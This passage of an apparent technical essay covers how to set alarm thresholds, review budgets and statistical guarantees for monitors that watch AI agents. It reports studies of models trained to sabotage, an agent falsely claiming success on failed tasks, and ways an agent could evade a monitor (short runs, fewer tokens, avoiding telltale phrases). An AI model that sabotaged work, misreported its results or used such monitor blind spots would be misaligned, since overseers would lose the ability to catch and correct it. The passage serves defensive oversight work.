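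If each miss costs $500, B is the cheapest setting. Reviewing its alarms takes a little more than one person's working day, while C needs five or six people and D about forty. If each miss costs $5,000, C is the cheapest, and even D costs less than A.

### The price of one more catch

At $10 a review, moving from setting A to B costs $160 for each extra catch (16 reviews), moving from B to C costs $1,340 (134 reviews), and moving from C to D costs about $15,700 (about 1,570 reviews). A looser setting is worthwhile only if a miss costs more than the extra catch.

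As with precision, the average hides the marginal cost. C's 17 catches cost about $304 each, which seems worthwhile when a miss costs $500, but its three additional catches over B cost $1,340 each.

All of these prices assume that a review takes five minutes. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), professional security analysts took roughly two minutes per suspicious email. (The paper labels the times as seconds, but they match its totals only if they are minutes.) A long agent transcript probably takes longer to review. If a review took 15 minutes and cost $30, B would still be the cheapest setting at $500 per miss, with a daily loss of $6,420 against $6,540 for A. At 20 minutes and $40, A would be cheaper. An evaluator should time some real reviews before relying on a table like this.

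### When the number of reviewers is fixed

Setting a price per review assumes that the company can always buy another one, which many teams can't do in the short term. Suppose the company has staff for at most 100 reviews a day. Their salaries are already paid, so those reviews cost nothing extra, but the company can't buy more. The best plan is then to review the 100 highest-scoring episodes, whether a miss costs $500 or $5,000. This requires a threshold slightly stricter than B's and would catch about 13 harmful episodes a day.

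Whether to hire more reviewers still depends on the price of a miss. Just short of B, one more review a day catches about 0.063 harmful episodes, which is worth $31 at $500 a miss. Beyond B, an extra review catches about 0.0075, worth less than $4 at the same price, so the company should pay for only 14 more reviews a day. At $5,000 a miss, each review beyond B is worth $37, and hiring four or five more people to run C would be worth the cost.

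When the queue is longer than the team can read, the team will catch fewer harmful episodes if it opens alarms in order of arrival. At C, 100 randomly chosen alarms out of 516 would contain about three harmful episodes, compared with 13 among the 100 highest scores. Lowering the threshold without hiring anyone would therefore cut the number of catches by three quarters, even though the monitor's recall would rise from 70% to 85%.

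Security operations centres, the teams that watch company networks for attacks, already have such queues. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, reports that companies get more than 3,000 alerts a day, that two thirds of these teams can't keep up and that in many organisations nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск*, a Russian trade article about AI investigators, cites a survey of 1,450 specialists who put the unhandled share at 63%. Antipov notes that the figure comes from people's answers, not system logs, and that the firm behind the survey sells detection tools. An alarm that nobody opens is a miss if the episode was harmful. If the invented company left 63% of B's alarms unopened, chosen at random, B's recall would fall from 70% to 26%.

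### Reviewers make mistakes too

The table also assumes that a reviewer who opens a harmful episode always recognises it. Without that assumption,

overall recall = monitor's recall × reviewer's recall

where the reviewer's recall covers only the harmful episodes that the monitor flagged. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that investigate security incidents, gives typical figures for experienced human analysts working under time pressure. They recognise 85–90% of true attacks and dismiss 70–80% of false alarms. With reviewers like that, B's recall drops from 70% to about 60–63%. The reviewers would also uphold 20 to 30 of the 100 daily false alarms, so about two thirds of the episodes they acted on would be harmless.

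*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a mathematical model in which human review lowers the detection rate. The automated system detects 98.4% of attacks, and analysts judge 90% of true attacks correctly. When analysts have time to review only 12% of alerts, the rest trigger a response without review, and the overall detection rate is 97.1%, with a false-alarm rate of 12.6%. When analysts review every alert, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.7%, but the detection rate falls to 88.5%, close to 0.984 × 0.90. Detection falls with more review because unreviewed alerts still trigger a response. If they lapsed instead, more review would raise the detection rate.

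A constant rate of reviewer error doesn't change the choice of setting much. If reviewers recognise 85% of harmful episodes at every setting, moving from A to B costs $188 per extra catch instead of $160, and moving from B to C costs about $1,580 instead of $1,340. It would matter more if reviewers got worse as false alarms increased. C catches more harmful episodes than B only if reviewers' recall at C is at least 82% of their recall at B. For example, if they recognise 85% of harmful episodes at B, where one alarm in eight is real, they must recognise at least 70% at C, where one in thirty is.

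### Approving commands by habit

An experiment on coding agents suggests that a drop of that size is realistic. Claude Code can ask its user to approve each command before it runs, which is like raising an alarm on every command, with a precision close to zero. Anthropic had an outside vendor run a study with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

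Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though testers who click through quickly are also more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt. The experiment can't separate fatigue from the effect of rarity, because every tester saw only one dangerous command. The testers also weren't protecting their own code, so people working on real projects may refuse more than 13.6% of dangerous commands.

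In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This is weaker evidence of careless review than it seems, because a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly every command were safe. Users reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they evidently read some requests with care. However, they may reject a safe plan because they disagree with its approach to the work.

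Users also turn the prompts off. By June 2026, about half of the active command-line users had written rules that approve some shell commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed. Axelsson had suggested that operators stop trusting a device well before half its alarms are false, and approval prompts are far beyond that point. The settings don't show whether people distrust the prompts or just find them slow, but in either case the disabled prompts catch nothing.

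Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, but the difference was in the same direction as in the experiment.

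### Deferring to a verdict of "safe"

Reviewers often see a machine's opinion next to the evidence. Antipov writes that analysts whom an AI had told "safe" missed three times as many attacks as analysts without the hint. This figure almost certainly comes from Bono's trial, which Microsoft ran. The miss rates in that trial were 46% with the hint and 17% without it.

Bono randomly assigned 167 security analysts to three groups and gave each analyst 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious, five of which were malicious. The first group (52 analysts) worked without AI. The second (56 analysts) saw an AI agent's verdict on every email with a short explanation, and knew that its "malicious" verdicts were right about 80% of the time and its "not malicious" verdicts about 95%. The third (59 analysts) received the emails in an order set by the AI, with those it classified as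 malicious first, but didn't know that an AI was involved.

The AI had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono planted two in each analyst's queue. One malicious email was labeled "not malicious" and one harmless email was labeled "malicious", each with a plausible explanation.

| Email | AI's verdict | Analysts who judged wrongly after seeing the verdict | Analysts who judged wrongly without AI |
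|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless | Malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless | Not malicious | 14% | 35% |
| Malicious | Not malicious | 46% | 17% |

Only the differences for "not malicious" verdicts are statistically significant. Analysts relied on these verdicts whether they were right or wrong. That was reasonable, since they believed the verdicts were right 95% of the time, and it cut their errors on harmless emails by more than half. The 46% figure, about 26 of 56 analysts, is rough because each analyst saw only one malicious email wrongly labeled "not malicious".

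Bono proposes that analysts stop reading the emails the AI has cleared and read only the ones it flags. If about 12% of emails were malicious and the AI made no mistakes, Bono calculates that these analysts would find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as analysts who read everything unaided. With an AI whose precision and recall were both 80%, they would find about five times as many. Most of the gain comes from skipping the cleared emails rather than from reading the AI's explanations.

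The effect on misses is less certain. With the 80% AI, overall recall would be 70% (the AI's 80% times the analysts' 88%), compared with 79% for analysts without AI. After adjusting for experience, Bono puts the difference at 4 points, finds it statistically insignificant and concludes that the time saved does not reduce protection. But a trial of this size could easily fail to detect a loss of several points, which would matter to a company whose misses are expensive.

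People don't defer to every verdict. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) studied an AI assistant that drafted reports in a working security operations centre. The assistant and the analysts directly disagreed on seven tickets, and each time the assistant had called the event malicious and the analyst closed it as benign. Only one of the seven was a clear error by the assistant. In others, they interpreted the same evidence differently, and analysts closed tickets because the suspicious traffic had already been blocked. The sample is small, but it fits Bono's finding that analysts keep using their own judgment when a machine reports danger.

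This suggests that an alarm from an agent monitor won't by itself make reviewers too trusting, but a note on the alarm saying that a second model considers the episode harmless might. However, most of Bono's flagged emails were malicious, while seven of B's eight alarms are false, so reviewers may be less diligent with B's queue.

### Putting a second model before the reviewer

Many systems save reviewers' time by having a stronger, slower model check each alarm before a person sees it. Suppose the invented company runs its monitor at setting C and sends all 516 daily alarms to a second model, which passes on 90% of the true alarms and 10% of the false ones. Reviewers then receive about 65 alarms a day, of which 15.3 are real, compared with 114 alarms and 14 real ones under setting B alone. If each check by the second model costs 10 cents and each miss costs $500, the daily loss is about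 $3,050, down from $4,140 under setting B alone.

The 10% must be measured on alarms that the first model actually raised. A second model that flags only 1% of ordinary benign episodes may flag a much larger share of those that the first model wrongly flagged, because those look suspicious. If it flagged half of them, reviewers would have to check 265 alarms a day instead of 65.

In Claude Code's classifier, the second stage cuts the false-alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4% but raises the miss rate on real dangerous actions from 6.6% to 17%. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data, Anthropic found that the miss rate rose from 1.8% to 5.7%. The second stage therefore discards about 95% of the false alarms it receives, along with about 11% of the true alarms on real actions and 4% of those on synthetic ones.

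The value of that exchange depends on how rare harm is. In the invented deployment, 60 of 500,000 actions a day are harmful. With Anthropic's error rates for real actions, the second stage would remove about 40,500 false alarms a day and lose about six true ones, or roughly 6,500 false alarms for each lost catch. If people had to read every alarm, keeping each of those catches would cost about $65,000. Claude Code's false alarms are much less expensive because most only make the agent try another route. But the software company Gusto found a block in about 10% of its sessions, and reading one in ten such sessions at the invented company would take 83 hours a day.

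OpenAI puts more layers in front of its staff. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four that come before human response, namely activation probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal state), a model that reviews what the agent did, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. Such a system can send staff very few episodes. IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents produced about 1,000 moderate alerts in five months, from tens of millions of episodes. That is six or seven alerts a day, which would occupy only one person even at an hour each. The share of episodes sent to staff was at most about one in 10,000. At that rate, staff can see most of the harmful episodes only if harm is about as rare. If 0.2% of episodes were harmful, as in the invented deployment, staff would see at most 5% of them.

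A second stage doesn't reduce human review if it is too cautious to dismiss false alarms. Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow* describes a test in which GPT-5-mini was the best of several models at recognising malicious activity but labelled every benign case "uncertain", so all the false alarms would still have gone to a person.

Two models can also miss the same kinds of harmful episodes, and the effect depends on how the models are connected. Suppose one catches 85% of harmful episodes and the other 90%.

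| How the two models work together | Recall if their misses are independent | Recall if the better model misses only episodes that the other also misses |
|---|---|---|
| An alarm needs both | 76.5% | 85% |
| Either can raise an alarm | 98.5% | 90% |

When an alarm needs both models, as in second-stage filtering, shared blind spots mean that the second model discards fewer true alarms, so they don't lower recall further. But the second model can't catch the first one's misses, because it never sees the episodes the first let through. Giving both models all the traffic would add little if they overlook the same things. Shared blind spots also make misses harder to discover. If the company uses the second model to check a sample of episodes that the first one cleared, it will overlook the same misses.

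*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) found this kind of overlap among AI systems that decide which security alerts a human analyst should see. It tested five approaches on 1,247 alerts, including 225 real attacks, and all five dismissed the same 26 attacks. If their errors had been independent, each would have had to miss about 65% of attacks for all five to miss that many. One common cause was that the systems searched the logs, found no records and took that as evidence that the alert was harmless. The paper's own system, AIDA, always retrieves some records before reaching a decision on an attack, and it sent 23 of the 26 to an analyst. Changing how a second model gathers evidence may therefore help more than choosing a larger one.

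People can also miss the same dangerous commands that a classifier misses. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier let 116 dangerous commands through, and human testers refused only six of those, or 5%, although they refused 13.6% of the commands overall. Adding human approval of every command would have raised recall from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Some designs remove the person from most cases. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) simulated the response to 73 network attacks over two days. When a person reviewed every alert, the defenders contained 32 attacks, with a median delay of 28.7 minutes and 76 reviews a day. When an AI closed the alerts it judged benign and isolated the affected machine or account on its own if it was at least 80% confident, the median delay fell to 8.9 minutes and the reviews to six a day. But the defenders contained only 17 attacks, and two of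 the AI's 16 daily actions affected innocent users or machines. Reviewing every alert required 140 more reviews over the two days and contained 15 more attacks, or about nine reviews for each extra attack. At $10 a review, each extra attack contained cost roughly $90, which is cheap.

### Reading the highest scores

Reviewers with little time can still contribute a lot if someone points them to the right transcripts. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested this at Anthropic by training three models to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and mixing them with two benign models. An automated auditor ran about 2,100 test conversations with the five models and scored the transcripts for various kinds of bad behaviour. Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two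 hours to identify the saboteurs.

Bowman identified all five models correctly. The automated auditor on its own exposed only one saboteur, which was trained on examples from a model told to do as much damage as possible. The auditor's summaries and average scores for the two subtler saboteurs did not stand out from those for the benign models. However, its scores for individual transcripts had almost always flagged the sabotage, and Bowman found it by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

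Averaging the scores had hidden the problem. If five transcripts out of 2,000 score 10 and the rest score 1, the mean is 1.02, and ordinary differences between models can easily hide the extra 0.02. Reading all 2,100 transcripts at five minutes each would have taken 175 hours. A reviewer can read 24 in two hours at that pace, so ranking the transcripts made the audit practical.

In this pre-release audit, the overseer had to judge whole models, so the results don't give a miss rate for a runtime monitor. The task was also easier than it might be in practice, because Treutlein and colleagues hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide. It was harder in one respect, because the benign models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. With better-behaved benign models, the average scores would have exposed all three saboteurs. For runtime monitoring, the audit supports spending a fixed number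 of review hours on the highest-scoring episodes and having a person read the full transcripts instead of summaries.

### When nobody can price the harm

An overseer can choose a setting without an exact figure for the cost of a miss, which is useful because any single dollar figure for a leaked customer database or a sabotaged safety test is hard to trust. At $10 a review, A is the cheapest setting if a miss costs between about $23 and $160. B is cheapest from there up to $1,340, C up to about $15,700, and D above that, so someone who can't tell whether a miss costs $2,000 or $12,000 can still choose C.

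If the range crosses one of those boundaries, the overseer can compare the two possible mistakes. Suppose a miss costs either $500 or $5,000. Choosing B wastes $10,980 a day if the higher figure is right, and choosing C wastes $2,520 a day if the lower one is. C has the lower expected cost if the higher figure has at least a 19% chance of being right.

Every threshold implies a price for a missed harmful episode, even if the company declines to name one. A company that runs its monitor at B when it could hire more reviewers is in effect refusing to pay $1,340 to catch another harmful episode. Managers who would never put a price on a data leak may be able to say whether they agree with that choice.

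A single price is also misleading when harms differ greatly. Anthropic grades harm from 0 to 10, where 0 is a reversible change such as overwriting a scratch file, 7 is harm such as deleting rows from a production database, and 10 is irreversible harm to the whole company. Suppose 18 of the invented company's 20 daily harmful episodes are minor and cost $100 each if missed, while two are serious and cost $10,000 each. Pricing every miss at the average of $1,090 would favor B. But if B catches only one of the serious episodes and C catches both, the daily loss is $11,640 at B and $5,460 at C. An evaluator therefore needs a separate miss rate for each class of harm, though the serious classes will usually have the fewest examples for measuring it.

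For the worst class of actions, an overseer may refuse any trade-off and set a limit instead, such as giving reviewers' time to the most severe alarms first. Claude Code has a class of actions, including sending secrets outside the company, that its classifier should never approve, whatever the user has asked for. Anthropic also still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, although its own testers let 86% of dangerous commands through. Those testers were approving one routine command after another, and a person who sees only a few serious requests a week may well read them more carefully.

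## Setting a threshold that keeps to the budget

Suppose the invented company has chosen setting B, which flags 1% of benign episodes, or about 100 a day. It still has to find the score threshold that produces that rate. It could pick the threshold that 1% of a sample of past benign episodes exceed, but this often gives a higher false alarm rate in deployment than it did on the sample.

### Why thresholds overshoot

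A threshold that meets the false-alarm budget on test data can still exceed it on new episodes, and chance is one cause. Suppose an evaluator has 100 benign episodes and a budget of 5%, and sets the threshold at the sixth-highest score, so that exactly five episodes exceed it. This leaves no margin for error, and there is a 62% chance that the true false-alarm rate is above 5% and an 18% chance that it is above 8%. Testing several monitors and keeping the one that looks best makes the overshoot worse.

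The past episodes may also differ from the new ones. *MOON* (2026) describes an agent that follows written directions through buildings and a monitor that tries to detect when the agent has gone off route, so the alarms concern failure rather than harm. The calibration runs used the training scenes, while the test runs used new ones. The thresholds were meant to flag 10% of successful runs on one benchmark and 7.5% on another, but they flagged 13.0% and 8.0%. The second overshoot could be chance, but the first probably isn't. The gap can be much larger. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested a robot monitor that flagged 26.5% of successful runs against a 5% target.

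False alarms don't always exceed the budget. *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (2026) calibrated robot failure detectors on 50 successful runs at a time. Across 112 combinations of detector and test condition, the median false-alarm rate was 9.7%, close to the intended level. Those figures appear to be averages over repeated calibrations, so the rate from a single set of 50 runs could be further from the intended level.

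A monitor that checks the score after every action also has many chances to raise a false alarm. Setting D flags only 1% of benign actions but 39.5% of benign episodes. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect in agents that answer questions and solve mathematics problems, where a failure is a wrong final answer. In one test, a language model estimated the chance of success after each step, and the monitor flagged a run if the estimate ever fell below 40%. On the HotpotQA question set, this flagged 60% of the successful runs, above the 40% target. Correcting the estimates to match real success rates did not bring false alarms within the target. An overseer can learn from an accurate probability how often runs with that score succeed, but not how many successful runs will dip that low at some point.

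The remedy is to record each benign run's highest suspicion score and set the threshold from those maxima. Each run then supplies one number, however often the monitor checked it. Longer runs still tend to have higher maxima, so false alarms will exceed the budget if the agent's tasks get longer. When Sadhuka and colleagues did this on HotpotQA, with a safety margin, false alarms fell to 12%, but recall fell from 84% to 36%. They recovered much of the recall by using all the scores so far to estimate how many times likelier that sequence is in a failed run than in a successful one. With the same 40% target, this combined score caught 78% of failures and flagged 31% of successes.

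### Adding up weak evidence

A simpler way to combine evidence is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for quality control. The monitor keeps a running sum *W* that starts at zero. After each action it adds the new suspicion score *S*, subtracts a fixed allowance *k*, and resets the sum to zero if it has gone negative:

*W*(new) = max(0, *W*(old) + *S* − *k*)

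The monitor raises an alarm when *W* reaches a threshold. Here *S* is a standardised score, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in benign runs. The allowance makes the sum drift downward during ordinary work, and the reset stops a long quiet stretch from building up credit that would hide later trouble. With an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 4, one run might go like this:

| Action | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
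|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score *S* | 0.3 | 2.0 | −1.2 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Running sum *W* | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4.7 |

Action 2 has the highest single score, but it is isolated, and the sum soon returns to zero. Actions 5 to 8 each score lower, but together they raise the alarm. The sum changes only when the agent acts, so, like Modgil's step-counting monitor, it doesn't depend on the time between actions.

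CUSUM works best for detecting problems that persist. A single dangerous command raises an alarm immediately only if its own score is high enough to push the sum past the threshold. An overseer worried about a single irreversible deletion therefore also needs to check each action separately.

### Time between false alarms

Some agents run for weeks with no clear end to a task, which leaves few whole episodes to count. Statisticians who study change detection use two other measures for such streams. The first is the average run length to false alarm, which *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) defines as the expected number of observations before an alarm when nothing has changed. The second is the detection delay, the number of observations between a real change and the alarm. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay (*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*,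 2021).

Raising the threshold often makes false alarms much rarer while adding little delay. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution and trouble raises their average by one standard deviation. With an allowance of 0.5, a CUSUM threshold of 4 gives a false alarm about every 340 actions and detects trouble after about 8 actions. A threshold of 5 gives a false alarm about every 940 actions and adds only two actions to the delay. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) reviews proofs that no other method has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM for the same average time to a false alarm. The classic proofs assume that observations are independent and that their distributions before and after the change are known, and an agent's actions don't meet these assumptions.

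An average run length is easy to convert to a workload. If the invented company's monitor raised a false alarm every 5,000 benign actions, the company would get about 100 false alarms a day, as at setting B. Delay is harder to convert to a miss rate, because the miss rate also depends on how long the trouble lasts. A monitor with a delay of 10 actions will usually miss an episode that ends 5 actions after the trouble starts.

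### Certifying a threshold

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) gives a procedure for choosing a setting that keeps an error rate within a limit, with a stated confidence. For a monitor's false-alarm rate, the procedure works as follows.

1. Set aside benign runs that played no part in building the monitor.
2. List the candidate thresholds from strictest to loosest, before looking at those runs.
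3. For the first threshold, count the benign runs it flags. Then calculate the probability of so few false alarms if the true rate were exactly at the budget. This is an exact binomial test.
4. If that probability is at most 5%, the threshold passes. Move to the next one.
5. Stop at the first threshold that fails, and use the last one that passed.

Suppose the company has 300 benign runs and a false-alarm budget of 5%.

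| Threshold | Benign runs flagged, out of 300 | Probability of so few if the true rate were 5% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | below 0.001% | passes |
| 0.90 | 3 | 0.02% | passes |
| 0.85 | 6 | 0.7% | passes |
| 0.80 | 8 | 3.4% | passes |
| 0.75 | 9 | 6.5% | fails |

The company should use 0.80. Because it tests the thresholds in a fixed order, strictest first, it can end up with one that breaks the budget only if the strictest such threshold passes its test by luck, and the chance of that is at most 5%. If it tested the five thresholds in any order and kept whichever it liked, a standard correction would lower the limit for each test from 5% to 1%, and the company would have to use 0.85.

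The chosen threshold flagged 2.7% of the benign runs, under the 5% budget. The margin guards against a sample that happens to trigger few alarms, and it shrinks as the number of runs grows. For a budget of 1%, a threshold can flag at most 4 benign runs out of 1,000, or 83 out of 10,000.

No threshold can pass if there are too few benign runs. Sadhuka and colleagues give the minimum number as log δ / log(1 − α), where α is the budget and δ is the accepted chance of error. At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), a 5% budget requires 59 benign runs, a 1% budget requires 299, and a 0.1% budget, which matches the false-alarm rate of setting A, requires 2,995. Even a threshold that flagged none of 200 benign runs would not pass for a 1% budget.

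The 95% confidence means that if many companies followed this procedure, each with a fresh sample, at most 5% of them would end up over budget. This holds only if the calibration runs are independent draws from the same mix of work as the deployment.

### Betting against a benign run

*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) points out that a classical statistical test can produce too many false positives if someone keeps checking the result as data arrive. Anytime-valid methods let the overseer check after every step and stop at any time without this problem.

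A monitor can measure the evidence against a run as the money held by a gambler who starts with $1 and bets at each step that the run is not benign. If the run is benign, every bet is fair or unfavorable, so the gambler will have at most $1 on average. The chance of ever reaching $20 is therefore at most one in 20. If it were higher, a gambler who quit on reaching $20 would have more than $1 on average. This result is called Ville's inequality. A monitor that raises an alarm when the money reaches 1/α dollars gives a false alarm in at most a share α of benign runs, however long they are.

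If the bets are fair, this guarantee needs no calibration runs. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, study a case where theory supplies fair bets. A barrier certificate gives each state of a machine a danger score, which must be at least 1 outside the safe region and must not rise on average from one step to the next. If both conditions hold, the chance of ever leaving the safe region is no more than the starting score. But a certificate learned from data may violate the second condition in deployment, so the monitor bets that the danger score will rise. At each step it multiplies its winnings by 1 + (stake × change in score), and it raises the stake when the score has recently been rising.

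Cao and colleagues simulated 1,000 runs of up to 400 steps from each of 1,000 starting states, with a false-alarm limit of 5%. With a valid certificate, the highest alarm rate from any starting state was 0.9%. They also tested two invalid certificates, and the alarm rate exceeded 5% from 82% of starting states with one and 79% with the other. An alarm means that the certificate no longer fits, which need not lead to harm. In one simulated system, about 47% of runs raised an alarm, but none left the safe region.

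They also tested thresholds that change during a run. An "impatient" threshold starts low and rises, which gives earlier alarms but weakens the guarantee, for instance from 5% to 13.6%. A "patient" one starts high and falls. In 180 simulated runs of a robot arm with deliberate faults, the arm left its permitted workspace in 46% of runs without intervention. When the arm was stopped at the alarm, that fell to 11% with the impatient threshold, 22% with a constant one and 36% with the patient one. In some of the misses, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up.

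Language-model agents have no such certificate, so the evaluator has to learn from past runs what a fair bet is. Sadhuka and colleagues tried a version of Ville's threshold with estimated odds, and it exceeded its target false-alarm rate on two of the three datasets in their main comparison. On HotpotQA the excess was slight, with 41% of successful runs flagged against a target of 40%. They recommend setting the threshold from held-out runs instead.

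The guarantee also applies to each episode separately, so with 10,000 episodes a day, a 5% limit would still allow the invented company about 500 false alarms a day. To keep the chance of even one false alarm in a day below 5%, the company would have to divide the 5% among all 10,000 episodes. The monitor would then raise an alarm only once the gambler had turned $1 into $200,000.

### CURA on 361 desktop tasks

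*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) combined CUSUM with Learn-then-Test to monitor an agent that operates a desktop computer. The agent completed 290 of 361 tasks from OSWorld, a public benchmark, and failed the other 71. The study measured failure, not harm. The agent's own reports were little help in detecting failures, because it claimed success in 64 of the 71 and never declared that it had failed.

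After each step, the monitor combines six signals, including the number of tokens the agent writes, phrases such as "going in circles" in its reasoning, how unusual the step's timing and length are, and how far the next screen differs from what a successful run would show. It standardises the signals against successful runs and feeds their total into a CUSUM with an allowance of 0.5. Kumar and colleagues set thresholds for three false-alarm budgets at 95% confidence. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their counts.

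| False-alarm budget | Successful runs flagged | Failures caught | Median steps from alarm to end of run | Share of all runs flagged | Probability gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% (7) | 28% (20) | 42 | 7.5% (27) | 3.8 |
| 10% | 6.6% (19) | 42% (30) | 31 | 13.6% (49) | 3.1 |
| 20% | 15.9% (46) | 61% (43) | 19 | 24.7% (89) | 2.5 |

False alarms stayed within all three budgets, but total alarms exceeded all three. An overseer with time to review 36 runs (10% of the total) might well choose the 10% budget, but would then receive 49 alarms, 19 false and 30 true. In the *MOON* test, where 36% of runs failed, the monitor flagged 29% of all runs with a 10% budget.

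The monitor clearly beats random flagging, though a perfect one would have a gain of 5.1 here. The false-alarm rates in the table come from the same successful runs that set the thresholds, so Kumar and colleagues repeated the procedure 200 times with separate test runs. False alarms averaged 1.9%, 5.6% and 14.0%, and recall fell to 24%, 41% and 56%. The test runs went over budget in 2.0%, 4.5% and 6.5% of the repeats, close to the 5% the procedure allows.

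Failed runs were on average 2.4 times as long as successful ones, so a monitor might do well just by measuring length. On completed runs, the total number of tokens had an AUROC of 0.80 and Kumar and colleagues' combined score had 0.83, a difference that could be due to chance. The final length is unknown during a run, so they also tested a CUSUM that uses only token counts and a rule that flags every run reaching a certain step, both at the same false-alarm budgets.

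| False-alarm budget | Caught by CURA | Caught by token CUSUM | Caught by step counter | Step at which the counter raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | 27% | 18% | 74 |
| 10% | 42% | 34% | 34% | 40 |
| 20% | 61% | 38% | 47% | 26 |

At the 5% budget, CURA caught only one more failure than the token CUSUM, and its average recall on separate test runs was slightly below the token CUSUM's figure in the table. At 10% it caught six more than either simple rule, and at 20% ten more than the step counter. The size of its lead is uncertain because there were only 71 failures. A rule that flags any run reaching step 40 catches a third of them.

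Kumar and colleagues also tried an anytime-valid version, which gave false alarms in 9.7% of successful runs with the limit set at 10%. It raised its alarms earlier but caught fewer failures.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would pass every test in the Learn-then-Test procedure, given enough benign runs. At the 10% budget, the failures CURA caught were mostly long runs in which the agent struggled. It caught 17 of the 28 failures on tasks that used several applications, but only two of nine in the web browser and none of five in the document editor and media player. Half of all failures were over within 23 steps, while the median alarm on a caught failure came 31 steps before the run ended. Most of the missed runs ended quickly, with little repetition, and with the agent confidently claiming success. A harmful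 episode that consists of one wrong deletion would probably look much more like these missed runs than like the ones CURA caught.

An evaluator can certify a miss rate by the same procedure, using harmful episodes instead of benign ones. Certifying a miss rate below 20% at 95% confidence takes at least 14 harmful episodes, all of them caught. Certifying one below 5% takes at least 59, again all caught. Few overseers have that many real harmful episodes, and a guarantee based on staged attacks applies only to similar attacks.

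The false-alarm rate is also an average over all kinds of work. At the 10% budget, CURA flagged 10.8% of the successful runs that used several applications and none of the 41 successful runs in the image editor and operating system. If users gave the agent more work that used several applications, the overall rate would rise even with the same agent and monitor.

A change in the agent can do more damage. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the model that writes the agent's plans with a stronger one, Claude Opus 5, the false-alarm rate at the old threshold tripled and the AUROC fell to 0.72. The monitor had learned what success looks like for the old agent. If the false-alarm rate tripled at setting B, the invented company would get about 300 false alarms a day, which would take 25 hours to review. A new threshold may not be enough to fix the monitor, since even after Kumar and colleagues refitted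 their combined score from scratch on a much weaker agent, it ranked failures slightly worse than run length alone.

None of these agents was trying to avoid the monitor. Kumar and colleagues point out that an agent with a reason to hide could write fewer tokens, avoid telltale phrases and keep its runs short. The miss rate would then rise even though false alarms on honest runs stayed within budget.

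### A recalibration routine

A company can turn these results into a routine.

1. **Convert the alarm budget into a false-alarm budget.** If every harmful episode might raise an alarm, the highest safe false-alarm rate is (τ − *p*) / (1 − *p*). For 100 reviews a day out of 10,000 episodes, with a prevalence of 0.2%, that is 0.8%. Since the daily count will vary by about 10 either way, a company that can't exceed 100 should aim for an average nearer 85.
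2. **Collect recent runs of the current agent.** They should cover at least a full week, because runs from a single day may share users and jobs. A few undetected harmful runs in the sample do limited damage. They tend to score high and push the threshold up, which costs some catches but doesn't increase false alarms.
3. **Split the runs.** Use one part to standardise the scores and the other to choose the threshold by Learn-then-Test, taking each run's highest score.
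4. **Compare the number of alarms with the expected number.** A daily test at the 5% level would give a false warning about every 20 days, so an anytime-valid test is better. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) uses Ville's inequality to build such a test for changes in a model's calibration, with a limit on the chance of ever giving a false warning.
5. **Recalibrate before every change to the model, its instructions or its tools.** The company can run the new version on test tasks first. Until it has enough benign runs, reviewers can read a fixed number of the highest-scoring episodes each day, which keeps to the budget at any threshold.
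6. **Read a sample of the new alarms before raising the threshold.** More alarms may mean that the agent's ordinary work has changed, or that it has begun to do more harm. A company that raises the threshold whenever alarms increase could end up treating the harm as normal.

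## Testing whether acting on an alarm helps

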